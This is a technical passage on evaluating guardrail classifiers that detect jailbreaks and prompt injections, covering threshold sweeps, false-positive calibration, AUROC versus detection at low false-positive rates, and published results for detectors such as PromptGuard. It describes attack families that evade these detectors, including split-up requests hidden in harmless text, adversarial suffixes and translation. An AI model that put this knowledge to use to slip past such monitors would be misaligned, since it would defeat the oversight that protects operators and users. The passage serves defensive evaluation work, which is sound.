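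The researchers tested three attack families. The guardrail flagged all 60 prompts with added adversarial noise and all 100 encoded prompts at the default threshold, with mean scores of 0.79 and 0.63 respectively. It flagged none of the 60 prompts in the third family, which breaks up a harmful request and places it inside harmless-looking text. The sweep shows the detection rate for this family next to "general recall", the detection rate for harmful prompts in general.

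| τ | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 (default) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third family flagged | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 58% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| General recall | 99.2% | 98.9% | 98.7% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 97.0% | 96.5% | 95.9% |

The sweep shows that the classifier gives these attacks low scores, but a much lower threshold would still flag them. The result at the default threshold alone would suggest that the classifier can't detect them. A grid in steps of 0.1, starting at 0.1, would have shown 0% at every threshold and missed the drop. The researchers call the drop a sharp cliff, and on the probability scale it is one. On the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1, the stretch from 0.03 to 0.07 is about as wide as the stretch from 0.5 to 0.71, so the attacks' scores are less tightly bunched than the plot suggests.

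General recall at the default threshold of 0.25 is given as 95.9% in the table, 99.1% in the accompanying text and 98.7% in a list of recommended thresholds. The table and the text both give 98.7% at 0.03. According to the text, then, lowering the threshold reduces recall by 0.4 points. This can't be right for one classifier and one set of prompts, because every prompt that scores at least 0.25 also scores at least 0.03. The table's figures fall steadily as the threshold rises, as they should. The figures may come from different classifiers or test sets, or some may be errors. The table's 95.9% is the most credible because it matches the recall reported for the same classifier in the main results. If it is correct, lowering the threshold to 0.03 increases general recall by 2.8 points.

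The scores reported for the third family raise a similar problem. According to the text, most of them lie between 0.019 and 0.023, with a mean of 0.05. A threshold of 0.03 would miss every prompt in that range, but the table lists all 60 as flagged at that threshold. The area under the tabulated curve gives a mean score between 0.047 and 0.057, depending on the curve's values between grid points. The reported mean of 0.05 fits the table, so the narrow range is probably the mistake. The percentages also correspond to whole numbers of prompts (45, 35 and 20 out of 60).

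The most important doubt concerns false alarms. The researchers report that the highest score among 2,000 benign test prompts was 0.027, so a threshold of 0.03 flags none of them. But at 0.25 they report a precision of 95.2%, which implies roughly 120 false alarms on a test set of that composition, and raising the threshold can't add false alarms on the same prompts. If 0.03 caught more attacks of every kind with no false alarms, there would be no reason to keep 0.25 as the default. The evidence that this family scores far below the others is fairly consistent, but the evidence that the lower threshold adds no false alarms is not. An operator would have to measure the false alarms at that threshold on other benign prompts.

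*Reflex-Guard* recommends using 0.03 only for prompts that show structural signs of the third family and 0.25 for everything else. This moves part of the problem to the step that recognises those signs. If it recognises a share r of the attacks, the combined detection rate is

r × D(0.03) + (1 − r) × D(0.25) = r × 100% + (1 − r) × 0% = r

so the arrangement is exactly as good as the recogniser. Ordinary prompts can show the same signs, as the researchers acknowledge, and they would then face the stricter threshold.

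The result for encoded prompts also depends on a step that decodes the text before it reaches the classifier. Without this step, detection at the default threshold fell from 100% to 7%, and the mean score fell from 0.63 to 0.09. The scores for a curve should therefore come from the whole deployed system, including any such preprocessing.

### Scores that run the other way

Everything so far assumes that a higher score means a more suspicious input. Some papers use the opposite convention, and a reader who overlooks this will read the curve backwards.

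*VLMShield* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for systems that accept both text and images. Raising its threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 reduces the share of missed attacks from 10.04% to zero and the share of benign inputs handled correctly from 100% to 83.84%. The description of the detector's training defines its output as the probability of an attack, but raising a threshold on that probability would have the opposite effects. The figures make sense if the threshold applies instead to the probability that an input is benign, so that an input must reach the threshold to pass. Such a threshold t corresponds to an attack-probability threshold of 1 − t. For example, requiring a benign probability of at least 0.3 is the same, apart from ties, as flagging an attack probability of 0.7 or more.

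| Threshold as published | Equivalent τ for attack probability | Attacks missed | Benign inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 10.04% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 5.27% | 0.66% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 3.67% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0% | 9.54% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0% | 16.16% |

The reversal can easily cause mistakes. Qi and colleagues suggest thresholds of 0.6 or less for security-critical applications, but on their scale that range includes the two settings at which attacks get through.

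After conversion, the table shows a plateau at τ of 0.5 and below, where the detector misses no attacks in this set and lowering τ only adds false alarms. The plateau ends somewhere between 0.5 and 0.6, where the grid has no points, so a threshold slightly above 0.5 might still have caught every attack with a false-alarm rate below 3.67%. The zero miss rate also deserves some caution, because Qi and colleagues report in their main results that 0.71% of attacks from the same benchmark got past the detector.

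An evaluator can usually tell whether higher scores indicate attacks or safe requests by scoring a few obvious attacks and a few ordinary requests and seeing which group scores higher. In a published table, missed attacks rise with the threshold if higher scores indicate attacks, and fall if they indicate safe requests.

### Varying the strength of the attack

An evasion-threshold curve uses a fixed set of attacks and varies the threshold. An older tradition in machine-learning security mainly varies the attacks instead. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) proposed that designers simulate attacks before deploying a classifier and measure how its performance declines as the attacker becomes more capable. The designer first specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and then generates test data to match.

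If a transformation comes in several strengths, the detection rate D(τ, strength) depends on both the threshold τ and the strength, so it forms a surface. The two methods give different views of this surface. The table below takes its first and last rows from the ten-seed example and adds an invented row for a milder version of the transformation.

| Strength | Flagged at τ = 0.1 | Flagged at τ = 0.5 | Flagged at τ = 0.9 |
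|---|---|---|---|
| None (originals) | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Mild | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Full | 7 | 4 | 2 |

Each row gives three points on an evasion-threshold curve. Each column shows how quickly protection declines at one threshold as the attack gets stronger. An operator who can still change the threshold needs the rows, but will learn more from a column once the threshold is fixed.

Biggio and colleagues tested spam filters against attacks of increasing strength. They trained eight filters on 10,000 e-mails, using two kinds of classifier and four vocabulary sizes, and tested them on the next 10,000. Their simulated attacker knew each filter completely and could add or disguise up to a set number of words per message. They measured the area under the ROC curve for false-positive rates from 0 to 10%, which summarises a range of thresholds rather than a single one. Without an attack, the eight filters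 performed about equally well. Under attack, their performance declined at very different rates, and a logistic regression with a 20,000-word vocabulary stayed ahead at every strength. The measured area reached zero for all eight after changes to between 30 and 50 words. The attack changed lists of the words in each message and didn't produce actual e-mails, so the experiment doesn't show whether a message with that many changes would still work as spam.

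Another example from Biggio and colleagues does fix an operating point. At the chosen threshold, a system that recognises people by face and fingerprint accepts 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of impostors. The acceptance rate for impostors rises to about 10% if they present a perfect copy of a user's face, and to about 70% if they present a perfect copy of the fingerprint. The system still accepts 90% of genuine users, since neither the threshold nor their scores have changed. This attack has no intermediate strengths, and Biggio and colleagues concede that assuming perfect copies may be too pessimistic.

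The surface never rises as the threshold increases. Whether the same is true as the transformation gets stronger depends on how the attacker works. The attacker in the spam example picks the most effective changes within the limit, and a higher limit still permits everything a lower one did, so the filter can't do better as the limit rises. If the transformation follows a fixed recipe, however, the filter may do better at higher strengths. Heavier misspelling may make a prompt look more suspicious, for example, as Armstrong and colleagues suspected in their results.

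Roli took part in a recent experiment of this kind on prompts, reported in *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues, 2026). The experiment tested HyPE, a detector for systems that generate or retrieve images. HyPE represents a prompt as a point in a curved space and flags it if the point lies farther than a learned radius from a fixed centre. The distance is the score and the radius is the threshold. The researchers attacked HyPE on 1,000 prompts, with full knowledge of how it works. A weight λ set the importance of evading HyPE relative to keeping the meaning of a harmful target prompt.

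| λ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 99% | 97% | 80% | 35% | 18% | 12% |
| Precision | 98% | 98% | 98% | 95% | 91% | 87% |

The radius stayed the same throughout, so this is a column of the surface. Precision fell only because HyPE flagged fewer attacks. The number of false alarms per attack, which equals detection rate × (1/precision − 1), was about 0.02 at both λ = 0 and λ = 1.

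λ is not a pure measure of strength, however. As it rises, the prompts lose much of their harmful intent, and Maljkovic and colleagues conclude that evading HyPE requires giving up harmfulness. Their examples support this for high values of λ. They do not count how many prompts were still harmful at each step, so the 35% detection rate at λ = 0.5 mixes real evasion with correct decisions on prompts that had become harmless. Another method of attack might also find a better compromise between the two aims.

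The HyPE prompts can't supply the rest of the surface either. The attack penalises a prompt only while it lies outside the radius, so many of the resulting prompts may end up just inside it. If an evaluator swept the threshold over these same prompts, the curve could drop steeply at the radius in use, and a slightly smaller radius would seem to solve the problem. But an attacker who knew the new radius would aim for that one, so attacks tuned to a threshold have to be generated again for each threshold. The spam attack avoids this difficulty because it pushes the score as low as the word limit allows, wherever the threshold lies.

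Qi and colleagues graded strength more literally by placing one harmful passage among an increasing number of ordinary ones. They kept the detector's threshold fixed and also measured how often the protected model produced a harmful answer.

| Passages in total | Attacks missed | Harmful answers | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.48% | 100% | 0.48% |
| 10 | 0.83% | 94.20% | 0.78% |
| 20 | 1.12% | 80.72% | 0.90% |
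| 50 | 4.97% | 62.70% | 3.12% |
| 100 | 8.73% | 43.80% | 3.82% |

They use the product as the share of attacks that both evade the detector and succeed. The product equals that share only if evasion and success are unrelated, or if the rate of harmful answers is measured on the missed attacks alone. Qi and colleagues define that rate over all inputs. With 100 passages, the true share could therefore be anywhere from zero, if every missed attack failed, to 8.73%, if every one succeeded. Recording both outcomes for each input would give the share directly.

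## Setting the threshold from the benign false-positive rate

A count of flagged attacks means little until the evaluator has also run benign inputs through the same classifier. A classifier that gives every input the highest possible score flags all transformed attacks at every threshold, so its evasion-threshold curve is a flat line at 100%. It is useless, though, because it also blocks every benign request. Real detectors can come close to this. One in *When Benchmarks Lie* catches 99.8% of attacks but also flags 82.4% of benign prompts.

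### The benign curve and the quantile rule

For m benign inputs, the benign curve gives the false-positive rate at each threshold:

F(τ) = (number of benign inputs with a score of at least τ) / m

The evaluator computes it in the same way as the detection rate D(τ), and it has the same descending steps.

Operators usually start from the false-positive rate they can tolerate, the target α. If a service receives 100,000 benign requests a day and its operator can accept 1,000 of them being wrongly blocked, α is 1%. Operators then score a set of benign inputs, called the calibration set, and use those scores to set the threshold.

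1. Sort the m benign scores from highest to lowest.
2. Multiply α by m and round down. The result, k, is the number of false alarms allowed.
3. Set τ just above the (k + 1)th highest score.

At most k calibration inputs score τ or higher, so F(τ) is no greater than α. Any lower threshold would also flag the (k + 1)th input. That input's score is the (1 − α) quantile of the benign scores, so a share 1 − α of them are at or below it. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) sets τ equal to this quantile and flags only scores strictly above it, which leads to the same decisions.

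Setting the threshold from the benign false-positive rate doesn't require attack scores, so an operator can do it before collecting any attacks, and the threshold stays the same for every transformation family. The method also works for scores that can't be read as probabilities, because only their order matters.

The threshold is chosen to make the false-positive rate on the calibration set close to α, so that rate doesn't show how often the classifier will flag other benign traffic. The evaluator has to measure the false-positive rate on benign inputs that were not used to set the threshold.

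### The ten-seed example with benign scores

Suppose the classifier from the previous section also scores 20 benign prompts. The six highest scores are 0.62, 0.35, 0.22, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.06, and the other fourteen are below 0.05.

| τ | Originals flagged (of 10) | Variants flagged (of 10) | Benign inputs flagged (of 20) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 5% |
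| 0.9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The quantile rule does a little better than these round numbers. The next table gives the lowest threshold for each number of false alarms.

| False alarms allowed | Target α | τ just above | Originals flagged | Variants flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.62 | 8 | 3 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.35 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.22 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.12 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.08 | 10 | 8 |

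At a 5% target, for example, the rule catches five variants with one false alarm, while the default threshold of 0.5 catches four with the same number of false alarms. The transformation's effect also looks larger here than on the evasion-threshold curve alone. A threshold that produces two false alarms catches every original, but one that produces four still misses two variants.

Twenty benign inputs are too few for a 1% false-positive target, because each false alarm adds five percentage points. The target allows 0.2 false alarms, which the rule rounds down to zero, so it returns the same threshold as for a target of 0% or 4%. An evaluator needs at least 100 benign inputs for a 1% target to allow one false alarm, and a rate based on a single false alarm is still very uncertain.

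### The ROC curve and AUROC

Plotting D(τ) against F(τ) as τ decreases gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For the variants in the example, the curve passes through 30% detection at a false-positive rate of 0%, 50% at 5% and 80% at 20%. A classifier that assigns scores at random follows the diagonal on average. A classifier that gives every input the same score has only the two end points, where it flags either nothing or everything.

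The ROC curve doesn't show the threshold on either axis, so it is suitable for comparing classifiers whose scores use different scales. For the same reason, readers can't use it to set a product's threshold or to see how far the attacks' scores lie from the threshold in use. The evasion-threshold curve shows the threshold but not the share of benign requests that are blocked. A report needs the information in both curves, which it can give by plotting D and F on the same threshold axis or by printing τ, D and F side by side.

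The AUROC, the chance that a random attack outscores a random benign input, equals the area under the ROC curve if ties count as half. It can also be written as an average over the attacks. Leaving ties aside,

AUROC = 1 − average of F(sᵢ) over all attacks

where F(sᵢ) is the share of benign inputs that outscore attack i, and so roughly the false-positive rate an operator must accept to catch it. In the example, the originals have an AUROC of 0.985. If the fourteen lowest benign scores are all below 0.02, the variants have an AUROC of 0.885, so an average of 11.5% of the benign inputs outscore each variant.

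A detector can score well on that average and still catch few attacks at low false-positive rates. Rates between 0 and 1%, where many operators would want to work, contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC. A detector that catches nothing until the false-positive rate reaches 5%, and everything from there on, has an AUROC of 0.95. Security researchers therefore often report the detection rate at a fixed low false-positive rate instead, written as "TPR at 1% FPR" or "recall at 1% FPR".

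### PromptGuard at three thresholds

In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) measured how well the first version of Meta's PromptGuard detects prompt injections when its false-positive rate must stay low. They built a benchmark from ordinary chat messages, benign prompts of the kind that applications assemble from instructions and data, and versions of such prompts with injected instructions. They then varied PromptGuard's decision threshold on a test set of about 24,000 prompts.

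| Threshold | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 22.8% |
| 0.999 | 1.8% | 17.0% |
| 0.99988 | 1.0% | 12.8% |

Jacob and colleagues doubt that any provider would want to block 3% of harmless use, as the default threshold does here. Holding false alarms to about 1% loses nearly half of the detections. Scores also need to be stored without rounding, as the third threshold shows. More than half of the benign prompts flagged at the 0.5 threshold have scores above 0.999, so the operator has to use the fourth and fifth decimal places to choose a threshold.

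The low detection rate may partly reflect a mismatch between the test and the product. PromptGuard had separate outputs for injections and jailbreaks, and the injection output flagged even harmless text such as a greeting. Jacob and colleagues used the jailbreak output on the advice of the model's developers. Some of their attacks only append another task to the data, without wording that overrides earlier instructions, and the jailbreak output may not have been meant to catch such text.

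Meta has since replaced PromptGuard and tells developers to migrate to Llama Prompt Guard 2, so these figures don't describe the current product. On Meta's private benchmark, the first version had an AUROC of 0.987 and detected 21.2% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. According to Meta's model card, the larger new model has an AUROC of 0.998 and detects 97.5%. AUROC had almost no room left to improve, while detection at the operating point more than quadrupled. Meta attributes the gain to a training objective that reliably gives the highest scores to prompts resembling known attacks. (*LlamaFirewall* prints the new model's AUROC as 0.98. Both values are compatible with the reported detection rate, but 0.98 may simply lack its last digit.)

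At a nominal 1% false-positive rate, the first PromptGuard's published detection rate is 12.8% in *PromptShield*, 21.2% on Meta's later benchmark, and 71% in an earlier Meta evaluation that Jacob and colleagues cite. These tests use different attacks and different benign prompts, and changing the benign prompts moves the threshold even if the attacks stay the same. TPR at 1% FPR is therefore comparable only between detectors tested on the same attacks and the same benign prompts.

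An operator can also set the threshold by limiting the number of tasks lost to false alarms instead of the number of false alarms. *LlamaFirewall* compares detectors that guard an AI agent against injected instructions, each at the threshold where its false alarms reduce the agent's completed tasks by 3%. Meta reports that, at these thresholds, the larger new model prevents 81.2% of attacks, the first PromptGuard 67.6% and ProtectAI's detector 22.2%. Lost tasks reflect the harm of false alarms to an operator more directly than the false-positive rate does, but the result depends on the agent and its tasks as well as on the classifier.

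### Rankings that change with the false-positive rate

Jacob and colleagues also trained their own detector and compared it with existing ones at several false-positive rates.

| Detector | AUROC | Detection at 1% FPR | At 0.1% FPR | At 0.05% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Fmops | 0.754 | 13.0% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
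| PromptShield, largest version | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

PromptGuard has a much higher AUROC than InjecGuard but detects fewer attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. Jacob and colleagues conclude that InjecGuard is better at low false-positive rates, but in their table PromptGuard leads at 0.1% and falls behind again at 0.05%. The ROC curves cross more than once, so neither detector is better in general.

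PromptShield's large lead should be interpreted with some caution. Its training and test data come from different datasets, but one team assembled both using the same four attack strategies, and the competing detectors were not trained on data built this way.

Jacob and colleagues set the thresholds in this comparison using the test prompts. They regret this and recommend using separate validation data. Their procedure is adequate for comparing detectors at the same false-positive rate, but it can't show whether a threshold would keep that rate on new traffic.

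Another of their experiments gives some evidence on this. They set thresholds using only application prompts, then applied them to ordinary chat messages. With a 1% target, the detector's false-positive rate on chat was 1.61% when its training data included chat and 2.15% when it didn't. With a 0.05% target, the rates were 0.06% and 0.32%, the second about six times the target.

### Thresholds from curated prompts

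Tehabsim and colleagues examined this problem by testing four detectors that use a language model's internal signals, along with a simple baseline that uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. The protected models were Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, chat models with seven or eight billion parameters released in 2023 and 2024. The attacks came from twelve published jailbreak families, including added suffixes, translation, persuasion and splitting. The simulated attackers did not adapt their prompts to the detectors.

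The researchers set each threshold using either 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, or about 1,000 from ToxicChat, a collection of prompts that real users had typed into a chatbot. They measured the realised false-positive rate on 500 other ToxicChat prompts and 500 from WildChat, another collection of real conversations.

MTK, the detector studied most closely, compares a prompt's internal representation at each layer of the language model with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half malicious. When its threshold was set on Dolly for a 5% false-positive rate, the rate stayed near 5% on other Dolly prompts but ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% on ToxicChat, depending on the language model. On WildChat, thresholds set on Dolly produced false-positive rates above the 5% target in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and language model.

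Chance doesn't explain this. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that a threshold estimated from 200 prompts should give a realised false-positive rate below about 9% in 95% of cases, but most combinations exceeded that. Smaller ToxicChat samples, matched in size to the Dolly sample, also gave MTK a lower false-positive rate. Removing WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

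MTK's false-positive rate on ToxicChat exceeded 5% partly because Dolly also supplied some of the benign reference prompts, so other Dolly prompts look unusually harmless and pull the threshold down. The reference prompts can't be the only cause, because the perplexity baseline has none and also exceeded 5% on ToxicChat with all four language models. MTK's developers describe calibrating on ToxicChat, so the excess comes from calibrating on curated prompts and is not necessarily a fault in their own procedure.

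Setting the threshold too low also inflates the detection rate. The table shows this for a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the language model's internal representations.

| Language model | FPR on ToxicChat, threshold from Dolly | Mean detection, threshold from Dolly | Mean detection, threshold from ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
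| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

Someone who read only the third column and the nominal 5% target would overestimate detection by 20 to 36 percentage points. Both detection columns use the same detector and attacks, and differ only in the benign prompts used to set the threshold.

### High AUROC, low detection

Thresholds set on real users' prompts gave MTK a false-positive rate of 3.2–5.4%, close to the 5% target. Its mean detection rate across the twelve families was 55–74%, but it missed almost everything in some families. Each cell below gives the AUROC, followed by the detection rate at the 5% target.

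| Family | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added suffix (SAA) | 0.942; 11.4% | 0.918; 0.2% | 0.981; 100% | 0.850; 2.6% |
| Translation | 0.902; 3.4% | 0.975; 75.2% | 0.958; 68.8% | 0.866; 10.8% |
| Evolved templates | 0.969; 93.6% | 0.984; 95.6% | 0.925; 10.8% | 0.961; 74.4% |
| Splitting | 0.922; 58.4% | 0.960; 86.2% | 0.928; 12.4% | 0.957; 78.8% |

For the suffix family on Llama 2, an AUROC of 0.942 means that, on average, 5.8% of benign prompts outscore each attack, slightly more than the target allows. The attacks also have similar scores, so nearly all of them fall just below the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues found that detection rises from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate rises from 5.4% to 7.6%. On 500 benign prompts, that is an increase from 27 to 38 false alarms.

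They also note that bell-shaped scores with the same AUROC would give much higher detection. If attack and benign scores are both normally distributed with equal spread, then

D = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − F))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an AUROC of 0.942 and a false-positive rate of 5.4%, the formula predicts a detection rate of about 73%, compared with the measured 11.4%. A reader who infers detection from AUROC is relying on an assumption of this kind.

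All 500 prompts in the original suffix family contain the same underlying request, which could explain why their scores are tightly bunched. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore combined the suffixes with 850 different requests. Detection on Llama 2 hardly changed, at 11.2%, but rose to 93.5% when they removed the suffixes, so the low detection comes from the suffixes rather than from one unusual request. But they did not optimise the suffixes again for the new requests, so some of these prompts may no longer work as attacks, and the detection rates measure how many attack prompts were flagged, not how many harmful answers were prevented.

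At a 1% false-positive target, none of the four internal detectors had a mean detection rate above 41.6% on any language model, although mean AUROC was as high as 0.962. On Llama 2, the perplexity baseline had a mean AUROC of only 0.574, not far above chance, but it detected 17.1% of attacks at this target, compared with 12.5% for MTK, whose mean AUROC was 0.935. Perplexity is nearly useless for fluent attacks, but it ranks suffix attacks above almost all benign text, so they are still flagged when the target is strict.

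### Ranking failures and operating-point failures

A low detection rate can have two causes, with different remedies. One is a ranking failure, in which the classifier doesn't score attacks above benign inputs, so no threshold separates them. HiddenDetect, another of the tested detectors, has an AUROC of 0.090 for the suffix family on Llama 3, so a randomly chosen benign prompt outscores a randomly chosen attack about 91% of the time. Lowering the threshold would block nearly all ordinary traffic before it caught most of these attacks, so only a different scoring method would help.

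In an operating-point failure, the classifier ranks the attacks above most benign inputs but below the few that determine the threshold. MTK's result for the suffix family on Llama 2 is an example. The operator could accept somewhat more false alarms, or the developer could examine the benign prompts that outscore the attacks and try to lower those prompts' scores. The evaluator can distinguish the two kinds of failure by how far the false-positive rate must rise before detection recovers. The distinction is a matter of degree because it depends on how many false alarms the operator can tolerate.

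An operating-point failure can also depend on the calibration sample. For the suffix family on Llama 2, a slightly different sample could move the threshold across most of the attacks, whereas the miss on Llama 3 persists under such changes. Detection also depends on the reference prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew only the reference bank, MTK's detection of the suffix family on Mistral ranged from 0 to 100%. The 100% in the table comes from the random seed in the released configuration, while the median over 50 seeds was 30.3%.

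They then replaced 200 malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling the suffix family and set the threshold again. On Llama 3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while mean detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection from 43.8% to 32.4% for the suffix family and from 47.2% to 9.5% for the others. A change that improves the curve for one family can therefore reduce detection of families that the evaluator didn't plot.

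The exact percentages may not carry over to newer language models or to classifiers that read only the text, and the researchers adapted some of the detectors themselves. But the gap between AUROC and detection at a low false-positive rate can occur with any scoring classifier because of how the two are computed.

### A test on text classifiers

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, found a similar gap with detectors that read the prompt itself. They trained several kinds of detector on 694 prompts, training each one three times with different random splits, and tested them on three prompt collections from other sources. They also ran LLM Guard, an existing product, without retraining it. The table compares the detector with the highest macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for attacks and benign prompts) to the one that detected the most attacks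 at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Test collection | Best macro-F1 (detection at 5% FPR) | Best detection at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | DeBERTa (52.2%) | RoBERTa with rule-based score (58.8%) |
| Injections and benign prompts that resemble them | Word-frequency model (54.5%) | DeBERTa (60.0%) |
| General injection benchmark | Embedding model with rule-based score (23.6%) | LLM Guard (33.3%) |

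The best model depends on the test collection and the measure, and some of the differences are unreliable. DeBERTa's 60.0% has a standard deviation of 36.9 points over the three training runs, so its lead over the word-frequency model could easily be due to chance.

One combined detector, which passes uncertain prompts from one model to another, had an AUROC of 0.9125 on held-out prompts from the training sources but detected no attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. That test set has only 40 benign prompts, so a single false alarm is a 2.5% rate, and a 1% limit allows none. One benign prompt with a very high score could have caused the result. But the detector also detected no attacks at this limit on the general injection benchmark, where the limit allows 19 false alarms among 1,993 benign prompts.

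The zeros occur because either some benign prompts outscore every attack, or attacks and benign prompts share the highest scores. Akinrele and Gowda suspect that such failures come from poor calibration, meaning scores that don't match observed frequencies, although they did not test this. Poor calibration can spoil a threshold chosen in advance, but it doesn't explain the zeros, because the researchers read these off the ROC curve, and correcting the scores without changing their order would not change that curve.

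### Tied and categorical scores

If many inputs share a score, the classifier has to flag all of them or none. Suppose 85% of attacks and 3% of benign inputs get a score of 1.0 and everything else gets 0. The only useful operating point is 85% detection at a false-positive rate of 3%. For a 1% target, the operator must set the threshold above 1.0, where the classifier flags nothing. The AUROC is still (1 + 0.85 − 0.03) / 2 = 0.91, because it counts ties as half.

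When scores are tied, it also matters whether a classifier flags scores at the threshold or only those above it. If 8 of 100 calibration inputs share the top score of 1.0, the 95% quantile is 1.0. With that threshold, a classifier that flags only higher scores flags nothing, while one that also flags scores of 1.0 has a false-positive rate of 8% instead of the intended 5%.

Akinrele and Gowda's results for the combined detector seem to reflect a large group of inputs tied at the top score. On the general injection benchmark, its mean detection rate was 6.89% at both 5% and 10% false positives, with a standard deviation of 11.93 points over three runs in both cases. These figures are possible only if it detected about 20.7% of attacks in one run and none in the other two. Without ties, about 199 benign prompts would have had to outscore all 1,993 attacks in each of those two runs, which is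 hard to reconcile with a mean AUROC of 0.77.

OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* page includes a similar result for a guardrail that checks an AI agent's function calls and their outputs. The guardrail asks a language model how confident it is, from 0 to 1, that an action departs from the user's request. OpenAI tested six models on 500 misaligned and 500 acceptable synthetic examples. With gpt-4.1-nano, the smallest model of its series, the AUROC is 0.9431, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate is 0.000. The other five models have recall of at least 0.986 at that rate.

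The page also gives gpt-4.1-nano's precision as 0.982 at a recall of 0.80. For 400 detected cases, this implies

400 × (1/0.982 − 1) ≈ 7 false alarms

or a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. Recall therefore jumps from zero to about 80% between false-positive rates of 1% and 1.5%. Ties would explain this if the model gave the same top confidence to about 400 misaligned actions and seven acceptable ones. OpenAI doesn't mention ties or publish the individual scores on the page, so this remains a conjecture.

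Guardrails that use named confidence levels or add up a few votes have the same limitation by design. An operator could reach intermediate false-positive rates, along a straight line between two points on the ROC curve, by flagging a random share of the tied inputs, but an attacker could then resend a blocked prompt and it might pass. For such classifiers, the evaluator can list every achievable pair of detection rate and false-positive rate. An operator who sees that gpt-4.1-nano detects 80% of attacks at a 1.5% false-positive rate can decide whether the extra half point over 1% is acceptable. Reporting only 0% detection at 1% would suggest that the model detects nothing.

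## Benign inputs and model updates that move the false-positive rate

A threshold can meet its false-positive target on the calibration set and still give a very different rate later. The previous section described one cause, which is calibrating on curated prompts instead of real users' prompts. The rate can also change when harmless inputs resemble attacks, have an unusual form, or are longer, or when a developer updates the language model that the classifier takes its scores from.

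### Benign text that resembles attacks

Hard benign prompts are harmless prompts that share words or structure with attacks. For example, a user may ask how prompt injection works, ask for help writing a system prompt (the standing instructions for a model), or tell the model to play a character. Such prompts are probably rare in a recipe assistant and common in a tool for software developers, so the same threshold can produce different false-positive rates in the two products.

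Shire and Kim included 1,472 hard benign prompts in PIDS-Bench. They took 872 from three public collections of instructions and conversations, choosing them by topic rather than by whether a detector had flagged them. They wrote the other 600, divided equally among eight categories including security education, policy discussion and fiction. Attacks mislabelled as benign could inflate the false-positive rate, so two members of the project independently checked 200 of the prompts. They agreed on whether the prompt was benign in 199 cases, and the first checker rejected three.

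The researchers trained three detectors on 27,093 other prompts. Two are small neural language models, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, and the third applies logistic regression to word frequencies. They trained each one five times from different random starting points, though the word-frequency model came out the same every time. An ordinary test set of 2,070 attacks and 1,848 benign prompts supplies the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate:

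F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. A detector with no false alarms still has to catch at least 90.5% of attacks to reach an F1 of 0.95, because 2 × 0.905 / 1.905 = 0.95. Like precision, F1 depends on the mix of attacks and benign prompts in the test.

The last column of the table gives the lowest false-positive rate on the public hard prompts at any threshold that keeps F1 at 0.95 or above, found by sweeping τ from 0 to 1. The other columns use τ = 0.5.

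| Detector | F1 | FPR, ordinary prompts | FPR, hard prompts from public collections | FPR, hard prompts written for the test | Lowest FPR on public hard prompts with F1 ≥ 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% | 22.6% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% | 27.7% |
| Word frequencies | 0.966 | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% | 24.1% |

At the default threshold, DeBERTa wrongly flags about 1 in 80 ordinary prompts but nearly 1 in 3 of the public hard prompts. Shire and Kim found no threshold, for any detector in any training run, that kept F1 at 0.95 or above and the false-positive rate on the hard prompts at 10% or below. The best single runs had false-positive rates of 15.0% for DeBERTa and 12.3% for DistilBERT. They think many operators would find even a 10% rate too high.

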